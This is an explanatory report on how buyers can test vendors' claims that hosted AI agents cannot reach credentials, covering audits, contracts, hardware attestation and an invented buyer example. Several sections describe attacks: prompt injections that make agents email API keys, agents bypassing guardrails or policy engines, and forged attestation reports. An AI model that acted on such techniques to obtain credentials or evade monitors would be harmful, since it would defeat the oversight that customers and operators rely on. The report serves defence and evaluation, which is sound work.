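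AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the schemes, since it covers what an agent can be made to do. But none of its nine requirements, as Resilient Cyber lists them, is specifically about keeping credentials out of a sandbox. The requirement to prevent unauthorised actions concerns how an agent uses the access it has been given, and an agent could pass a test of this even if its environment contained a readable key that it didn't use. Adversarial testers might look for the key, or they might instead try to make the agent produce harmful text. The certificate is therefore evidence about credentials only if the test plan includes them. arc42's *AIUC-1* also notes that the scheme is the commercial initiative of one small company, so it lacks the wide review behind an ISO standard.

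| Evidence | Does it require a test of credential isolation? | What would make it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | No | A listed control on sandbox credentials, with a test |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | No | A scope that includes the sandboxes, and the controls chosen for them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No | A risk assessment that covers the agent's credentials |
| Penetration test report | Only if the agreed scope does | Testers who ran code in the sandbox and searched for keys |
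| AIUC-1 certificate | Not by name | An adversarial test that tried to obtain a planted key |

### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a company that automates the preparation of compliance reports, of often arranging for auditors to skip that work. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real checks. It also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian certification businesses operating through US shell companies.

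The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) identifies the writer as a former Delve client and reports that Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building software, announced moves to rival platforms. Both outlets confirm that the accusations were made and had consequences, but neither reports a finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body that the accusations are true.

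Delve's founders deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech. One founder described the break with Y Combinator as "parting ways". In its written reply, *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it issues no audit reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It describes its pre-filled board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct.

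Part of this reply is reasonable. Many companies use the same controls, so their reports will share some language, and management is supposed to write the system description, with or without software. But Delve also says that customers receive a draft report to edit and that "next" the auditors independently test the controls. That order is normal if the draft contains only the system description, but if it also contains test results or conclusions, someone wrote them before the tests. Delve doesn't specify which, and this is the central point in dispute.

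The AICPA has since issued guidance that helps to separate the two cases. It is for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's examinations don't meet professional standards if they have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures because the firm didn't tailor them to each client. Shared wording about controls can be innocent, but two different companies would rarely need exactly the same tests.

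The guidance also warns that reviewers often can't detect the problem from one file. If they see warning signs, they may select about five examinations by different partners and compare them. A buyer usually has only one report from the vendor and can't make that comparison, so a report that is one of hundreds of copies can look entirely normal to them.

### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can lose independence without any fraud. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how business arrangements with tool companies like Delve can threaten it. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one tool company has a financial reason to keep that company happy. The tool company may also set deadlines, attend the auditor's discussions with clients, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. Some tool companies sell the software and the examination together and set the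 fee for both, though professional rules require the auditor to set the examination fee.

None of these arrangements proves that an auditor did poor work, and the Journal of Accountancy acknowledges that the tools can collect evidence more efficiently than people sending screenshots. The auditor has to identify the threats and reduce them, and must decline or end the work if it can't. A promise of a "100% pass rate" is a clearer warning sign, because nobody can honestly guarantee the result of an examination before it happens.

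An auditor's independence doesn't guarantee that the audit covers the agent. In the example of the outage agent, a completely independent auditor could still never look at a sandbox. Using a tool company's standard list of controls makes this more likely, because a list written for ordinary software companies will focus on staff accounts and laptops. The vendor has to add the agent to that list.

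### Warranties

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* notes that organisations that relied on a flawed audit report may end up liable for it. A customer's contract can move some of that liability back to the vendor.

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true. "The agent has no access to credentials" makes a poor one, because the parties could later disagree about whether it covers possession, reachability, delegated use or exposure as data. A usable warranty would name the credentials and deal with each sense separately:

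- Code in the agent's sandbox cannot read a listed credential at any time, including during a tool call.
- That code cannot obtain a listed credential, even by asking a person to approve a login.
- The agent can use listed credentials only for the actions in an attached schedule.
- The vendor removes recognisable secrets from tool output before the model receives it, and tells the customer about any that it later finds there.

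The last promise has to be weaker than the others because customers' own logs can contain secrets. A vendor that makes this promise absolute probably hasn't considered them.

A warranty is also evidence, since a vendor that doubts its own isolation has a reason not to sign. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a false promise would cost the vendor. Suppose the contract limits liability to one year's fees of $200,000, and the vendor sees a 10% chance that a customer will prove a breach. The expected cost of signing is $20,000, so a vendor with serious doubts could still sign to win the sale. A careless promise would cost more if the contract set a higher limit for breaches involving credentials, or let the customer recover the cost of replacing every exposed key, which can be large even if no attacker used one.

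Many contracts also state that the written agreement replaces all earlier statements. If a vendor's website promises that credential theft is "structurally impossible", the customer may then have no contractual claim based on that promise unless the contract repeats it.

A contractual promise can also improve the audit. Sikich's *How TSC Trust Services Criteria Can Improve Your Business* advises companies to review their contracts and terms of service when deciding what a SOC 2 examination should cover. A vendor that has promised many customers that its sandboxes hold no credentials will find it harder to omit that promise from the principal commitments in its system description. If the description includes the promise, the auditor has a reason to test it.

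### Audit rights, notice of changes and incident reports

A warranty is of little use if the customer can never discover that it is false. Many contracts grant a "right to audit" that the vendor can satisfy by sending its latest SOC 2 report, which does not help if the examination left out the sandbox. A right to test would let the customer plant a dummy key and search for it from inside its own sandbox. Vendors have good reasons to refuse tests that could affect other customers, but this test stays within the customer's own account. For components that only the vendor can see, such as the broker, the contract could instead require an independent tester and specify what to examine.

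The notice clause should list the changes that require notice, because the phrase "material changes to security" lets the vendor decide which changes count. For an agent, the list would include a new login method, a wider execution role, a different network default, a new place where credentials are stored, a move to another sandbox provider and a stronger model. The customer needs the notice before the change takes effect, so that it can repeat its tests or decline the new feature.

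Incident clauses often apply only after someone has gained unauthorised access to customer data. Such a clause would not cover a key that the agent could read for a month if there was no record of the key being used. Logs often can't show whether code read a credential, so the vendor could truthfully report "no evidence of access" and owe the customer no notice. The clause should apply as soon as the vendor learns that a listed credential was readable or obtainable from a sandbox, so that the customer can replace the key without waiting for proof of theft.

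### False security claims and the FTC

A vendor's public statements can have legal consequences even if its contract excludes those statements. The US Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices, including statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a vendor should test the claim "agents cannot reach your credentials" before publishing it.

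The FTC's case against Zoom is the closest parallel to a vendor's claim that its agents cannot reach credentials. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people in a meeting hold the keys to its content. In its 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it read that content. The charge did not depend on anyone having misused the keys. By the same reasoning, a vendor's claim may be deceptive if its agents can read a cloud key, even if none ever has.

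The FTC also acts on security claims made to business customers. In 2016, Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 over allegations that it had falsely advertised industry-standard encryption. In 2025, the FTC finalised an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which it accused of misleading customers about the quality of its security.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were false. Zoom paid no fine, but its order forbids further misrepresentations and requires outside assessments of its security programme every two years. Customers can't sue under the FTC's statute. These cases give buyers some reason to expect careful wording, particularly from large vendors, but they offer no compensation if the wording is wrong.

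### What remains of the SolarWinds case

In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, alleging that they had defrauded investors. Russian hackers had earlier used a SolarWinds update to break into its customers' systems. The suit was based partly on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong passwords and tight limits on staff access. According to the SEC, internal messages described weak passwords and widespread administrator rights.

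In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement continue. The judge rejected the claims based on blog posts and press releases because the general remarks in them were too vague for investors to rely on. The Security Statement was specific enough, and although the company had written it for customers, investors could read it too.

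The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and can't bring them again. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The alleged fraud was never proved, and the company was not held liable. The 2024 decision still shows how a court may treat a detailed security page. However, the court assumed that the SEC's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and its decision doesn't bind other courts.

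For a company with public investors, claiming that "credentials never enter the sandbox" is therefore riskier than saying "we take security seriously", particularly if its own engineers have written that credentials do enter. A vendor can reduce that risk by making the claim accurate or vague, and AWS's latest description of AgentCore's sandbox mode is both. Buyers who need a precise claim may get one only in a contract.

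## What hardware attestation can prove

Contracts and auditors' reports depend on people to describe the vendor's system accurately. With hardware attestation, a processor instead signs a statement identifying the software that a machine loaded into a protected environment, and the customer can check the signature remotely. The statement does not establish what the software does or which secrets it holds, so attestation alone can't support a claim about credentials.

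### How a processor identifies software

A protected environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the host's operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Many recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine. They encrypt its memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

Suppose a vendor says that its credential broker is version 3.1 of a published program. The customer can check this as follows:

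1. The vendor starts a protected environment and loads the broker into it.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the loaded software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes, and stores it where the software can't alter it.
3. The customer's verifier, a program that checks attestations, sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
4. The processor puts the hash and the nonce in a report and signs it with a key that the software can't read.
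5. The verifier checks the signature against the processor maker's certificates, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the hash with the approved value for version 3.1.

Without the nonce, a vendor could save a report from an honest broker, replace the broker and keep sending the old report. A vendor could also pass the nonce to an honest machine while the customer's data went to another one. To prevent this, the report should include a hash of the public key that secures the customer's connection:

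report = signature(software hash, nonce, hash of connection key)

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verifier in a system of this kind would detect tampering. The verifier rejected all 10 attempts with altered code, all 100 with an altered report and all 100 with an altered agent reply. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the results mainly show that the researchers implemented the checks correctly.

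### A known program can still hold a key

A broker that copies a cloud key into every sandbox will pass attestation if it is the broker the verifier expects. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee only that a "correctly constructed" program does what it is told. To establish that the running software holds no credentials, a customer also needs code that someone can inspect, a build that reproduces the hash, a measured configuration, and no secrets injected later.

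A code reviewer has to look for keys stored in the software and for instructions that would fetch one, such as a request to the metadata service. But the processor hashes the finished program, not the source code that people read. Two builds of the same source often differ because build tools insert dates or pick up newer libraries. In a reproducible build, the same source and tools always produce identical files, so the customer can build the program and calculate the expected hash. Otherwise, the customer has to trust the vendor's statement that the hash corresponds to the source code.

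Software that contains no key can receive one through its settings. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in protected environments, warned in the notes for an early release that the release did not measure environment variables, so two containers could have produced the same hash even if only one had a cloud key in its environment. The warning is too old to be evidence about current versions, but it gives customers a reason to ask which settings the hash covers.

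A secret can also arrive after the attestation check. Red Hat describes an OpenShift feature that lets the customer give a pod a pointer to a secret instead of the secret itself. Once the pod passes attestation, the platform fetches the real secret and places it in an environment variable or a mounted volume. This is a sensible way to protect ordinary software from the host's administrators. But if the pod ran an agent's commands, passing attestation would give the agent the credential.

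When all four conditions hold, the evidence can be stronger than a test that found no problems, because the inspected code also governs situations that no tester tried. But the evidence only describes the software as it was when it loaded. An attacker who exploits a flaw can take over a running program without changing the hash that the processor recorded at loading.

### When the code is private

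Many vendors will object that they can't publish their code because competitors would copy it. Jin, Duan and colleagues accept this objection for an agent's prompts and other internal parts. A customer who can't see the code can use its hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since the last report, but not that it was safe to begin with.

A vendor can answer part of the objection by publishing only the broker and the code that creates sandboxes, while keeping the rest of the agent private. If even those parts are secret, the vendor could let a program inspect them inside a protected environment. The two sides first agree on a public inspection program, f. It takes a public list of checks, x, and the vendor's private code, s, and produces a result:

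r = f(x, s)

The processor signs the hash of f together with a hash of x and r. If the result includes the hash of the private code, the customer can compare it with the hash in reports from the live broker. If they match, the customer knows, without seeing the running code, that it passed the checks.

Schnabl and colleagues proposed a related method, "attestable audits", in 2025. As Jin, Duan and colleagues describe it, a user can verify that the AI model they are talking to has passed a security audit. Applying this to a broker's code would extend the method, and the result would be only as reliable as the program that inspects the code. A scanner can find an AWS key in a file, but no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever fetch one. The method is reasonable when the code must stay secret, but weaker than letting skilled people read the code.

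### Releasing a cloud key only to the broker

Attestation is more useful when access to the credential depends on it. In conditional key release, a key service releases a secret only to software whose signed report meets a rule. Microsoft documents this for Azure's confidential containers. The customer creates an exportable key with a release policy, gives the container a managed identity that can use the key service, and sets an enforcement policy for the container. The container then requests a hardware report from its AMD processor.

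Suppose a customer wants a vendor's broker to use an AWS key that can only read. A simplified version would work like this:

1. The customer inspects the broker's source code, builds it and calculates its hash, which begins with `7c1e`.
2. The customer creates a new AWS key, encrypts it with a second key, K, and deletes the unencrypted copy. K goes into a key service that the customer controls.
3. The customer sets a rule that the service may release K only to an environment whose report contains the approved hash.
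4. The vendor starts the broker and gives it the encrypted AWS key. The broker sends the key service a report containing its hash and a fresh public key.
5. The service checks the report and sends K, encrypted so that only the broker can read it. The broker decrypts the AWS key and uses it to sign the agent's approved requests.

If a vendor employee alters the broker to print the key, the broker's hash changes and the key service will not release the key. The service also rejects requests from the agent's sandbox. To test the hash check, the customer can request a dummy key with a slightly altered broker, which should fail, and then with the approved broker, which should succeed.

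| Premise | What conditional release contributes |
|---|---|
| The list of credentials is complete | Nothing, because the rule covers one named key |
| None of them is placed in the sandbox | Strong support for this key, if the broker's code never passes it on and no other copy exists |
| None of them can be fetched from the sandbox | Strong support for this key, but none for other keys, such as those from a metadata service |
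| Delegated use is narrow | Support only if the hash covers the broker's policy, and the key's permissions still need checking |
| The deployed system matches the description | Strong support for the broker, none for unmeasured parts |
| It stays that way | Good support, because an altered broker can't get K when it starts |

If the vendor runs the key service, it controls the rule, and one of its employees can add the altered broker's hash to the list. If the customer runs it, every update to the broker needs the customer's approval. This is inconvenient, but the customer gets advance notice of changes without relying on the vendor to honor a contract. A broker that is already running keeps the AWS key even after the customer withdraws approval, so the customer also has to replace the key.

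### Proving that a check ran

Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin, Duan and colleagues, is for people who use an agent on someone else's server and can't tell whether the developer really runs the guardrail it advertises. A guardrail here is a program that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. The system puts a public guardrail in a wrapper program that runs inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, a type of protected environment. AWS's platform hashes the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. For each request, the platform signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the request and the reply.

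Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Producing an attestation report took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run the same agent, mostly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

A vendor could use this design to prove that a public filter had checked every tool result for passwords. But the researchers warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove the agent is safe. In their tests, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways around it.

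For infrastructure agents, a more important warning in the paper is that the private agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands, because both run in the same enclave and the platform doesn't measure the agent. The paper recommends restricting the private part to text, such as prompts. An agent that manages servers has to run commands, so it would need a separate sandbox, which the attestation report would not cover.

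The user also has to trust AWS to measure the wrapper and protect the signing key. That is reasonable if a small vendor makes the claim and AWS only hosts the vendor's system. If AWS used the same kind of report to support a claim about its own agents, it would be both making the claim and signing the evidence.

### Measuring the agent, the model and the policy

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, which measures much more of the system. Several agents share one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, and their models run on an Nvidia graphics processor with its own protected mode. Omega's attestation reports cover the platform, the agent's code, the model, the policy that limits tool calls, and each task's input and result.

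Repeating all these measurements for every task would be slow, because attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega instead uses differential attestation, which reuses those results and measures only what is new. This adds about 0.2 seconds for a task's input and output.

The policy matters most for credentials, because Omega checks each tool call against it outside the agent and a customer can verify which policy applied. In one test attack, a planted instruction told the agent to email the contents of a file of API keys. Data theft succeeded in 99.5% of attempts without a policy and in none with one. Success rates for four other kinds of attack fell from between 90% and 100% to zero, though one of these results relied on a user refusing a confirmation request.

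The researchers wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so the zeros show that Omega enforces a suitable policy but don't show that customers will write one. They also tested a prototype without trusted boot or the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the policy engine. The results therefore don't show whether Omega can withstand an agent that attacks the engine itself.

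### A separate machine for the real credentials

An attested broker is of limited use if the agent can bypass it or take over the machine it runs on. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) addresses this with two protected virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools. The other, the Airlock machine, runs the supervisor from NVIDIA's OpenShell, which holds the real credentials and checks requests. The agent gets only placeholders.

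The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, so all its network traffic and files pass through the Airlock machine. Trusted firmware stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else, and neither machine can change this rule while running. The Airlock machine's report covers its own software, the identity of the agent's machine and the restriction on sharing memory.

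This is better evidence than a report on a broker alone, because it also covers routes that bypass the broker. For example, even if the agent had taken control of its own machine's kernel, its request to a metadata service would still have to pass the Airlock machine's network policy.

The hash of the agent's machine covers its initial state, such as the kernel, but not its files, which come from the Airlock machine's storage. A project file could therefore contain a password without changing the hash. A service's reply could also contain a credential, as with other brokers.

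Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 without it, an increase of 7%. Work on the machine itself took a third longer, but the overall increase was smaller because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. An optional log, tied to the attested software and stored outside the machine, raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

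Airlock needs security features that no commercial Arm processor had when the researchers tested it. They checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a small board that lacks the hardware protection. The results show that the design works with a real agent at a tolerable slowdown, but not how well it would contain an agent trying to escape, because the researchers measured only performance and supported the security claims only by argument.

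### Attesting behaviour instead of code

A prompt injection can take over an agent without changing its code, so the hash of that code stays the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes attesting what an agent does, using a system called AEGIS built for computing clusters that many scientists share. Each agent has a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data it may use. Monitoring software records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a verifier, every second by default. The verifier can have the cluster slow, suspend or end the agent's job.

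In the researchers' tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack, three times out of three, after a median of about half a second. It raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows. But before AEGIS detected them, the attacks had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the kind. An AWS secret key is 40 characters long, so even the smallest median leak was big enough to hold one.

AEGIS is therefore better suited to limiting bulk data theft than to keeping a credential secret. The signature also comes from monitoring software, not a processor. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel and the monitor are trustworthy, so an agent that took control of the kernel could falsify the evidence. Behavioural attestation is closer to a signed log with a fast alarm than to hardware attestation, and it can't show that an agent was unable to read a key.

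### Flaws in software that passes attestation

Software that handles attested secrets can have ordinary bugs. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Azure's confidential containers that could expose "secret tokens and keys". The software stored sensitive information in plain text, according to Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-23655* (2026). Customers had to install version 2.12 of Azure's confidential sidecar containers, which Microsoft recommends as a model for conditional key release.

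Microsoft fixed another flaw on the same day. K7 Computing's *CVE-2026-21522* (2026) says the flaw could let an attacker run code in a compromised container and potentially expose "attested secrets". Kaspersky's *KLA90913* (2026) lists three more flaws from March. One was an insecure default setting, which Microsoft corrected on its own servers without any action by customers, according to its *MSRC_CVE-2026-26122* (2026). Microsoft's researchers found both the plain-text storage and the insecure default, and the public records list no known attacks using either.

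Despite these flaws, a container with the old sidecar could have passed attestation with a valid processor signature, because its hash was on the approved list. The customer has to remove that hash from the release rule after updating. Otherwise, someone who can choose which version to start could run the flawed one and still receive the key.

### Forged reports

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that threaten the signature: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device between a memory module and the main board. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit how these processors encrypt memory. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains, for WireTap, that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can write known data, record the resulting ciphertexts as a codebook and use it to decrypt secrets, including the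 key that signs the reports.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, works on current Intel and AMD servers with a device that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, so it affects the kinds of hardware that Omega relies on. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical hashes that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A vendor with the key needed for such a forgery could claim to run any software.

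AMD and Intel do not plan to fix this vulnerability to physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. That position has some merit, because the attacker needs access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

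But a protected environment is meant partly to keep the cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes, and the provider's staff can physically access the machines. Battering RAM treats rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and police as realistic attackers, according to SecurityWeek. Excluding physical attacks therefore leaves out some of the people customers most want protection from.

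These attacks require installing a device in the server, which a hijacked agent can't do, so they don't help it escape or read a key. They matter when the customer doubts the vendor's honesty and the vendor, or someone working with it, has physical access to a suitable processor. The customer then needs evidence of where the machine is and who can open it, which the attestation signature doesn't provide.

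### What vendors offer now

Vendors can already rent the parts for an attested broker. AWS sells Nitro Enclaves, Microsoft offers conditional key release for its containers, and Red Hat's platform delivers secrets after attestation. Omega, Proof-of-Guardrail and Airlock are research systems, so they show only what a vendor could offer. Several Microsoft employees co-wrote the Airlock paper, and the system builds on NVIDIA's OpenShell, but this doesn't mean that customers of either company's agents receive attestation reports. Abdollahi and colleagues mention that NVIDIA promotes a related design, Sentry, which would enforce policies on a separate network processor.

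The public evidence that two leading hosted agents protect credentials does not include hardware attestation. Microsoft gives three other reasons for calling credential theft from Azure SRE Agent "structurally impossible". The evidence that Claude Managed Agents keeps GitHub tokens out of its sandbox comes from Anthropic's own descriptions. Buyers would need to ask vendors whether they offer attestation for another product or under a private agreement, since these companies or their competitors may do so.

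A vendor that offers hardware attestation can demonstrate it quickly by returning a signed report containing a nonce the buyer has just chosen. The buyer also needs the approved hash, the source code or an inspection result behind it, and a list of the components and settings the hash covers. A vendor that says only that its agents run on "confidential computing" may be describing encrypted memory, which protects data from the host but not from the agent.

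## How a buyer can assess a vendor's claim

A buyer can rarely prove that a vendor's agent has no access to credentials. It can find out which version of the claim the vendor will defend, test part of that version, and limit the damage if the rest is false. Each step uses the results of earlier ones:

1. Rewrite the vendor's sentence as a precise claim.
2. List the credentials at stake.
3. Get a diagram that shows where each one sits.
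4. Request evidence for each of the six premises.
5. Test the claim in the buyer's own configuration.
6. Limit the agent's permissions in case the claim is false.
7. Set dates and events for checking again.

The following example shows how the steps work. Its companies, answers, test results and figures are all invented. Larkfield, a parcel-delivery company, wants to buy Podwright, an agent that investigates failures in Kubernetes clusters. Larkfield's cluster runs on AWS. The vendor promises on its website, "Our agent diagnoses your cluster without access to cluster configuration or cloud credentials."

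### Rewriting the sentence

Read literally, Podwright's sentence can't be true. An agent that diagnoses a failing service has to read the service's deployment settings, such as its memory limit, and most engineers would call those cluster configuration. Podwright confirms that it means the kubeconfig. Larkfield then asks about each sense of access:

| Larkfield's question | Podwright's answer |
|---|---|
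| Can code in the sandbox read a credential? | No, our broker holds them |
| Can that code obtain one? | No, we block the metadata service |
| What can the agent do with the broker's credentials? | Make read-only requests |
| Can secrets reach the agent in logs or settings? | Yes, although we filter out common key formats |

The last answer counts in Podwright's favour because it is candid. Larkfield turns the answers into a claim and asks Podwright to confirm it in writing:

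"Code in the sandbox can never read or obtain a credential for Larkfield's cluster, Larkfield's AWS account or Podwright's own infrastructure, even during a tool call. The broker gives the agent read-only access. The claim does not cover secrets in Larkfield's own logs and settings."

This claim is longer than the original and promises less in one respect, but a test can now contradict it.

### Finding where each credential sits

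Larkfield starts its list with its own records, which show every cluster account and AWS role it created for Podwright. It asks Podwright for the rest. It also asks whether Podwright's agent passes work to other agents, because those agents may hold their own credentials. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) warns that agents choose one another by their declared capabilities, and that nothing in the chain detects a false declaration. Podwright says its agent works alone.

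An ordinary architecture diagram shows where a vendor stores credentials. Larkfield also needs to know where they are while a tool runs, so it asks Podwright to fill in a table:

| Credential | Between tool calls | During a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Token for Larkfield's cluster | Broker | Broker |
| Keys for a role in Larkfield's AWS account | Broker | (left blank) |
| Token for Podwright's own cluster | Not in the sandbox | Not in the sandbox |
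| Keys for the role of the machine that runs the sandbox | Metadata service, blocked | Metadata service, blocked |
| Passwords in Larkfield's logs and settings | Larkfield's cluster | Sandbox, if the filter misses them |

The blank cell may be an oversight. It is also the obvious place to test first.

### What to accept as evidence

| Premise | Adequate evidence | Weak evidence | Sign of trouble |
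|---|---|---|---|
| The list of credentials is complete | A list that matches the cloud's and cluster's own records, plus a scan of what the agent will read | A statement that the product is "secretless" | The vendor lists the customer's credentials but not its own |
| None of them is placed in the sandbox | The template that creates sandboxes, plus a search during tool calls that also found a planted dummy key | A design diagram | The vendor answers with the name of its sandbox technology |
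| None of them can be fetched from the sandbox | Settings that close each known route, plus failed attempts with positive controls | One failed request to the metadata service | The vendor says only that the role has few permissions |
| Delegated use is narrow | The broker's policy and the role's permissions, plus refused attempts at forbidden actions | A "read-only" label | The broker approves any request to a listed host |
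| The deployed system matches the description | An independent test of the live service that covers the relevant component | An auditor's report that never mentions the sandbox | Two of the vendor's documents disagree |
| It stays that way | Tests that run after each release, plus a contract that requires notice of listed changes | A test result with no date | Defaults change without an announcement |

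A vendor may have good reasons for withholding some of this. For example, a sandbox template can help an attacker, so Podwright declines to send its own but shows it to Larkfield's engineer on a video call. The call is weaker evidence than a copy, because the engineer can't examine the template at leisure or confirm that it is the one in use, but it is still much better than a diagram. If a vendor offers conditional key release, the buyer can get stronger evidence for one named key.

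An auditor's report can be adequate evidence for the fifth premise if the auditor tested the sandbox or the broker. A warranty gives the buyer a remedy if a premise proves false, but neither a warranty nor an auditor's report can replace a missing row.

### Declared and proved controls

AgentSpec, an open-source tool for describing and auditing agents, gives each agent one score for declared controls, which somebody says exist, and another for proved controls, which somebody has tested and seen working. In the example in AgentSpec's *Proof Integration Guide*, the declared score is 65 out of 100 and the proved score is 35, and four rules still need an outside test.

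AgentSpec's *Compliance & Audit* explains the calculation. Each rule has a weight, from 4 for a critical rule to 1 for a minor one:

declared score = 100 × (weight of rules that pass on paper) / (total weight)

proved score = 100 × (weight of rules with evidence) / (total weight)

The example grades the declared score D and the proved score F. The scale in *Compliance & Audit* would grade 65 a C, so a buyer should check the rules behind a grade before relying on it.

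A declared score has some value because it shows what the developer has thought about, and buyers can hold the developer to it later. But AgentSpec's *Probe Coverage* states that every audit rule currently checks only the agent's description file, so the score falls if the developer forgets to list a real protection and rises if they list one that doesn't exist.

Proof records can also mislead. Each one lists the tester, method and result, and can include an expiry date. AgentSpec's sample test for rate limiting checks only that the agent returns no internal server errors and that fewer than 1% of requests fail. An agent with no rate limit could pass, yet the limit appears in the sample record as "100% enforced". A buyer should ask to see the test as well as the record.

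Larkfield adopts the distinction but not the score, because an average would let good evidence about one premise hide the absence of evidence about another. So far, Podwright has declared all six premises, and Larkfield has seen partial evidence for one, from the template on the video call.

### Microsoft's five questions

After the incidents with Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft published five questions for companies that build agent platforms. Buyers can ask them too:

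| Question, in brief | Good answer | Bearing on credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the machinery that supplies its tools, identity, policy or credentials? | No | Direct: it covers possession and reachability |
| Can the agent get the same effect by another route that avoids the control? | No | Direct for delegated use |
| By which paths can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system? | A complete list | Direct: it covers exposure as data, and theft |
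| Can the platform trace each important effect to a requester, an action, its evidence and an authority? | Yes | Indirect: it helps to investigate misuse |
| If evidence is missing or out of date, does the action reliably stop being automatic? | Yes | Little: it concerns the agent's judgement |

Microsoft writes that a "no" to any of the five questions meant it wasn't running a guarded agent. This can't be literally right, because "no" is the safe answer to the first two and the third isn't a yes-or-no question. A buyer who copies the questions into a form should write the desired answer beside each.

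The first question is the best one to ask about credentials, because a vendor can't answer it properly without saying where its harness and broker run and whether the agent's code can read their files. The fifth question matters a great deal for an agent that restarts or deletes things, but an agent could pass it even with an administrator's kubeconfig in its sandbox.

None of the questions is about how the vendor knows its answers are true. Podwright answers "no" to the first two within an hour, but this doesn't prove any of its claims.

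### The test that failed

Podwright, the vendor, demonstrates its agent on a sample cluster, and a search of the demonstration's sandbox finds no credentials. With Podwright's permission, Larkfield, the buyer, repeats the search in a trial account connected to a test cluster. The test cluster has the same settings as Larkfield's production cluster, including a connection to AWS, which the demonstration did not use.

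Larkfield records its results using two rules from *Control 1.29 — Verification Testing*, a set of instructions for testing network controls on agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The first rule is to start with the test that all the others depend on. In that document, the tester starts by confirming that the agent's traffic appears in the log, because otherwise every later result is inconclusive. The second rule is that a test of whether a request is blocked passes only if the request fails and the log shows that the intended policy blocked it.

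| Larkfield's test | Result |
|---|---|
| Search for a dummy key planted in the sandbox | Found, so the search works |
| Search for real credentials between tool calls | None found |
| Search during a Kubernetes call | None found |
| Search during an AWS call | **Failed: temporary AWS keys in the tool's environment variables** |
| Request keys from the metadata service | Refused, and Podwright's log names the rule |
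| Ask the broker to delete a test pod | Refused, and the broker's log names the policy |
| Read deployment settings that contain a dummy password | The password reached the agent, as Podwright had warned |

The failed test needs no positive control. Larkfield's engineer copies the keys to a laptop and queries AWS for the identity they belong to. The query returns the role Larkfield created for Podwright, so a thief could also have used the keys outside the sandbox.

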